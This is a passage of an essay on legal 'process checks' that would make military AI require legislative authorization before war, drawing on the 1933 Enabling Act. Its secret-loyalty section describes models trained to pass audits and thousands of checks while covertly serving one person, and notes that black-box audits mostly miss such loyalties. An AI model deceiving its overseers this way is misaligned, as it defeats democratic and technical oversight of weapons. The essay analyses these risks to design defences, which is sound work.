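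The staff of the legislature's register hold the signing key, so anyone who controls the staff can publish a resolution that never passed, and no signature check would detect it. Hundreds of legislators would soon realize that they had never voted for it, but a missile could hit its target within minutes. The staff could also delay publishing a repeal, which would be less conspicuous because they could blame a backlog. Legislatures with strong rules face this risk too. In the United States, the Government Publishing Office belongs to the legislative branch, but the president nominates its director. A second register, run by the courts, would make both abuses harder if the machine had to consult it too.

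A supplier could deliver software that passes every test and still serves one person. The supplier's executives are best placed to arrange this, and outsiders might never find out. A government can also get more compliant software by switching suppliers, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms. Switching is easier to detect, and it would be pointless if a statute bound every supplier.

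Even a model that is honest when delivered can be changed later. Forethought points out that an update to a widely used model could remove its safeguards or give it a hidden loyalty. The supplier, the armed forces' own technicians or an intruder could send such an update, and it would be easy to miss among many routine ones. The weapons could be built to reject any update not signed by people from several institutions. Before signing, those people could run the new version on a few thousand past orders and examine every answer that changed.

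### The Enabling Act of March 1933

On 23 March 1933 the German parliament, the Reichstag, passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it for four years, including laws that departed from the constitution. The constitution required a national law to declare war. Once the act was in force, the cabinet could make that law alone, and the law would have satisfied a process check.

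An amendment to the constitution needed two-thirds of the elected members to be present and two-thirds of those present to vote for it. The Enabling Act met both requirements:

| | Required | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Members present | 432 of 647 | 538 |
| Votes in favour | 359 of 538 | 444 |

All 94 votes against the Enabling Act came from the Social Democrats. Of the 109 absent members, 81 were Communists, whom the government had kept out, and 26 were Social Democrats. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933* reports that many members had fled, were under arrest or had been killed by the Nazis. The SA and SS, the Nazi party's paramilitaries, had massed around the opera house where the Reichstag was meeting. The Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act* reports that Hitler offered the members a choice "between war or peace".

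Neither the absences nor the pressure on the Catholic Centre Party, whose 72 members present all voted yes, decided the result alone. If every absent member had attended and voted no, the act would still have passed with 12 votes to spare. If only the 72 Centre members had changed their votes to no, it would have passed with 372 votes, 13 more than it needed. If both had happened, it would have received 372 votes out of 647 and fallen 60 votes short.

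*Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Schneider, 1953) draws on the minutes of the meetings in which the cabinet prepared the vote. Interior Minister Wilhelm Frick feared a boycott. If the Social Democrats and the small Bavarian People's Party had stayed away along with the Communists, only 427 members would have remained, five short of the quorum. Frick therefore proposed a rule of procedure that counted members as present if they were absent without an excuse. The Reichstag's president, the Nazi Hermann Göring, alone decided which excuses to accept. The Reichstag adopted the rule just before it debated the act, over the Social Democrats' objections.

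Schneider considers the rule a breach of the constitution, although enough members attended that it wasn't needed. Göring also left the Communists out of his count and announced that the Reichstag had 566 members instead of 647. The government created a legal basis for cancelling the Communists' seats only on 31 March, in a law it made under the Enabling Act itself.

The second chamber, the Reichsrat, represented the German states, and its delegates had to vote as their state governments instructed. By late March the Nazis controlled all those governments, in several cases through commissioners whom Hitler's government had installed. In October 1932 a court had ruled that the elected government of Prussia, the largest state, should keep its votes in the Reichsrat. An emergency decree of 6 February 1933 transferred those votes to a commissioner, Franz von Papen, who was also Hitler's vice-chancellor.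 On the evening of 23 March the Reichsrat let the act through unanimously and without debate.

Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 contained limits that a machine could have read, but they restrained Hitler very little. The act was to lapse if another government replaced "the present" one. When the leader of Hitler's main coalition partner left the cabinet in June 1933, lawyers generally held that the government was the same as long as Hitler was chancellor. The act also protected the Reichsrat as an institution, but the government abolished it in February 1934. By 1937, when the act was due to expire, the Reichstag consisted entirely of Nazis, and it extended the act that year and again in 1939. In May 1943 Hitler extended it by his own decree. A machine that required a vote of the Reichstag would have rejected that decree, but by then the act had been in force for ten years.

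### Could a machine recognize a free vote?

A check that counted votes and confirmed the president's signature would have accepted the Enabling Act as valid, even if it had counted every absent member as a vote against.

A stricter check could have failed the act without any view of Hitler's programme. It could have compared the list of elected members with the list of those the state kept out, and found 81 names on both. It could also have checked the Prussian delegates in the Reichsrat against the court's ruling, and found that the wrong government had sent them. But the designers would have had to include these tests in advance. Schneider believes that most German lawyers in 1933 would not have concluded that excluding the Communists stopped the Reichstag from being a parliament. A designer who followed their opinion would have built a check that passed the act. Whether the act met the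 constitution's requirements is still disputed, according to the Deutscher Bundestag.

A modern legislature could write the test into law, so that no authorization of war counts if the state has detained or barred a member without the legislature's consent. Germany's present constitution already requires the Bundestag's consent for most arrests of its members. But the records of arrests would come from the police, whom the government may control. A government could also let every member attend but threaten their families.

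Suppose the governing party's militia surrounds the legislature in the depot example while every member votes. A machine could count the armed men near the chamber but could not tell from the count why they are there. On 13 January 2021, thousands of National Guard troops protected the US Capitol while the House of Representatives impeached President Trump, a week after a mob stormed the building. A rule against armed men near the chamber would have invalidated that vote as well as the one in 1933. To tell the two votes apart, a machine would have to judge whom the armed men were protecting and whether the members were afraid of them.

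Deception is just as hard to test for. Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor from the Centre Party, recalled that Hitler and Frick had promised the party a letter about restoring civil liberties in return for its votes. The letter never came. Schneider thinks Brüning misremembered when these talks took place, but does not doubt that negotiations happened. Legislators often trade votes for promises, and some turn out to be worthless. A machine would need a theory of political bargaining to decide when a broken promise makes a vote invalid.

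A machine that judged whether members were frightened or misled could reject a large majority's decision. This would give it much the same power as judging whether the war is just, even though the judgement is about politics. A secret ballot would reduce the fear without involving the machine, but voters could no longer hold their representatives responsible for a war. Designers would do better to have the machine check whether members were detained or excluded, where records can show a clear breach, and leave intimidation to courts and to the people who receive the orders.

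### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to work for them while it appears to serve its users. A military AI that was secretly loyal to a general might check thousands of orders correctly and then pass the one unauthorized order he needed. Forethought distinguishes this from a simple backdoor, which produces a fixed behaviour on a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal model would look for ways to help the person it served in situations that nobody had planned for.

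In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very hard to hide a secret loyalty in a prominent model, because doing so would take a lot of technical work and the deception developers could then train into models was easy to discover. It expected this to change as AI took over building AI. An executive could then tell one generation of models to make the next one loyal to him, and no engineer would have to know. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits without inside access mostly missed a planted loyalty, while checks on the training data did better.

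Forethought's defences include:

- buying military AI from several suppliers that do not depend on the same AI company
- splitting the development of a model between teams, so that the people who write its rules are not the ones who train it
- taking a fingerprint of the finished model, a digest of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and storing copies in several safe places
- giving outside auditors access to the model's internal workings, training data and code
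- publishing the rules the model is supposed to follow, with secret parts removed if necessary

Using several suppliers, like dividing the weapons among many officers, protects better against a coup than against an unauthorized war. If three suppliers each build a third of the weapons, one compromised model is enough to attack the depot. A safer design would put all three suppliers' checks in every weapon and let it fire only if all three passed, but a fault in any one check could then stop the weapon from firing.

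Splitting the work means a plotter needs accomplices in several teams, though Forethought acknowledges that two people could still conspire to write and approve the necessary code. A fingerprint of the model would reveal tampering after training, but not a secret loyalty that was already present. The fingerprint also changes with every legitimate update, so someone still has to inspect the new version. Published rules would let the opposition see whether the model is supposed to check for a vote, but a secretly loyal model would appear to follow them.

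Outside audits are the most direct test, but they depend on the company's cooperation. If a company refuses full access, Forethought proposes that the company's own staff run the deeper audits and outsiders run more limited ones. This is a weak safeguard if the suspect is the company's chief executive. Giving the model less to decide would be safer. If fixed code has the final say on signatures and dates, a secretly loyal model could not invent a vote, though it could still misread the scope of a resolution.

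Civilian companies already do parts of this. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave, and software companies routinely use fingerprints and divided duties. But all five are still only proposals as safeguards for a military process check. Forethought's later *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* still lists logging of government AI use and better auditing among the measures Congress should require, and reports that no specific rules govern general-purpose AI in the American military.

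### How hard the rule should be to change

If a simple majority can abolish the check, a government with a majority can quickly capture it. Requiring a two-thirds majority instead lets a minority keep a bad rule in force. In the Bundestag, for example, 211 of the 630 members can block a constitutional amendment that the other 419 want.

German lawyers argued about a similar problem before 1933. Carl Schmitt, who later defended Nazi rule, held that the power to amend the constitution did not include the power to destroy its basic structure. Gerhard Anschütz, the leading commentator on the constitution, answered that nothing in the text supported this limit, so a two-thirds majority could change anything, even democracy. Most lawyers agreed with Anschütz, as Schneider recounts. After the war, West Germany adopted a constitution with such a limit. Its Article 79 protects certain principles,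 including democracy and the federal system, from any amendment.

An unchangeable rule would be a poor choice for a process check, because the check's details will need to change. A new kind of weapon may fall outside the law's definitions, or a fault in the check may cause too many false refusals. But protecting the check from repeal limits a later majority less than protecting a policy would. The majority can still vote for any war it wants, and loses only the power to use the machines in a war without a vote.

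The legislature could therefore make the check easy to strengthen but delay any change that weakens it until after the next election, which would give voters a chance to stop it. The American Constitution treats changes to the pay of members of Congress this way. Urgent faults would still need a faster remedy, such as the draft law's 30-day waiver, but a government with a majority could renew the waiver every month and never restore the check. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal would largely prevent this.

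None of this would have stopped Hitler, because the Enabling Act won the votes of more than two-thirds of all elected members, after an election held amid Nazi violence. A government that can arrest legislators can meet almost any voting threshold. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but expects them to reduce the danger anyway, because some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The same seems true of a process check, since a president willing to use an obedient robot army might not be willing to arrest legislators to get one.

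### Whether a passed check discourages refusal

A process check could make an unjust war easier to fight. An officer with doubts about the war might see the word "authorized" on a screen and stop asking questions, in which case the check would weaken the human refusal it was meant to supplement.

The Enabling Act provides some evidence for this. Schneider agrees with Arnold Brecht, who had represented Prussia's elected government in the Reichsrat, that judges and officials would probably have defended the republic against an openly illegal coup. Once the president had appointed Hitler chancellor and the Reichstag had passed the act, they seemed to have no choice but to obey. In 1930, Hitler had testified at the treason trial of several army officers and sworn that his party would use only constitutional means. He later explained that he had wanted to take power legally to avoid trouble with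 the army.

Brecht's judgement is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows how officials would have reacted to an illegal coup. Many disliked the republic anyway, and after the war it was convenient to say that the law had left them no choice. Hitler's explanation is better evidence of what he expected than of what the army would have done. The bombing of the school in Minab is a modern parallel, because some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. That suggests people may stop checking something when they believe a machine is checking it, but the case concerned targets, not the legality of a war.

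Defenders of the check can reply that the vote itself makes the war seem legitimate, and that officers would know about the vote without a machine. The check might also encourage officers to refuse when there has been no vote. Captain Smith asked a court whether Congress had authorized the war against ISIS and never got an answer. If a machine had refused to fight for lack of authorization, an officer in his position could have cited that refusal to a superior as well as his own opinion. The check could therefore make officers more or less likely to refuse, depending on whether the legislature had voted to authorize the war.

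Designers can reduce the danger by wording the result carefully. "No missing authorization found" is a weaker claim than "authorized", and much weaker than "lawful". Crews could also be taught in training that the check would pass a war approved by a frightened or deceived legislature. There seems to be no published experiment on whether such wording makes a difference. An army could run one in its exercises by giving every officer the same order in a properly authorized but plainly unjust war and showing only half of them the machine's result.
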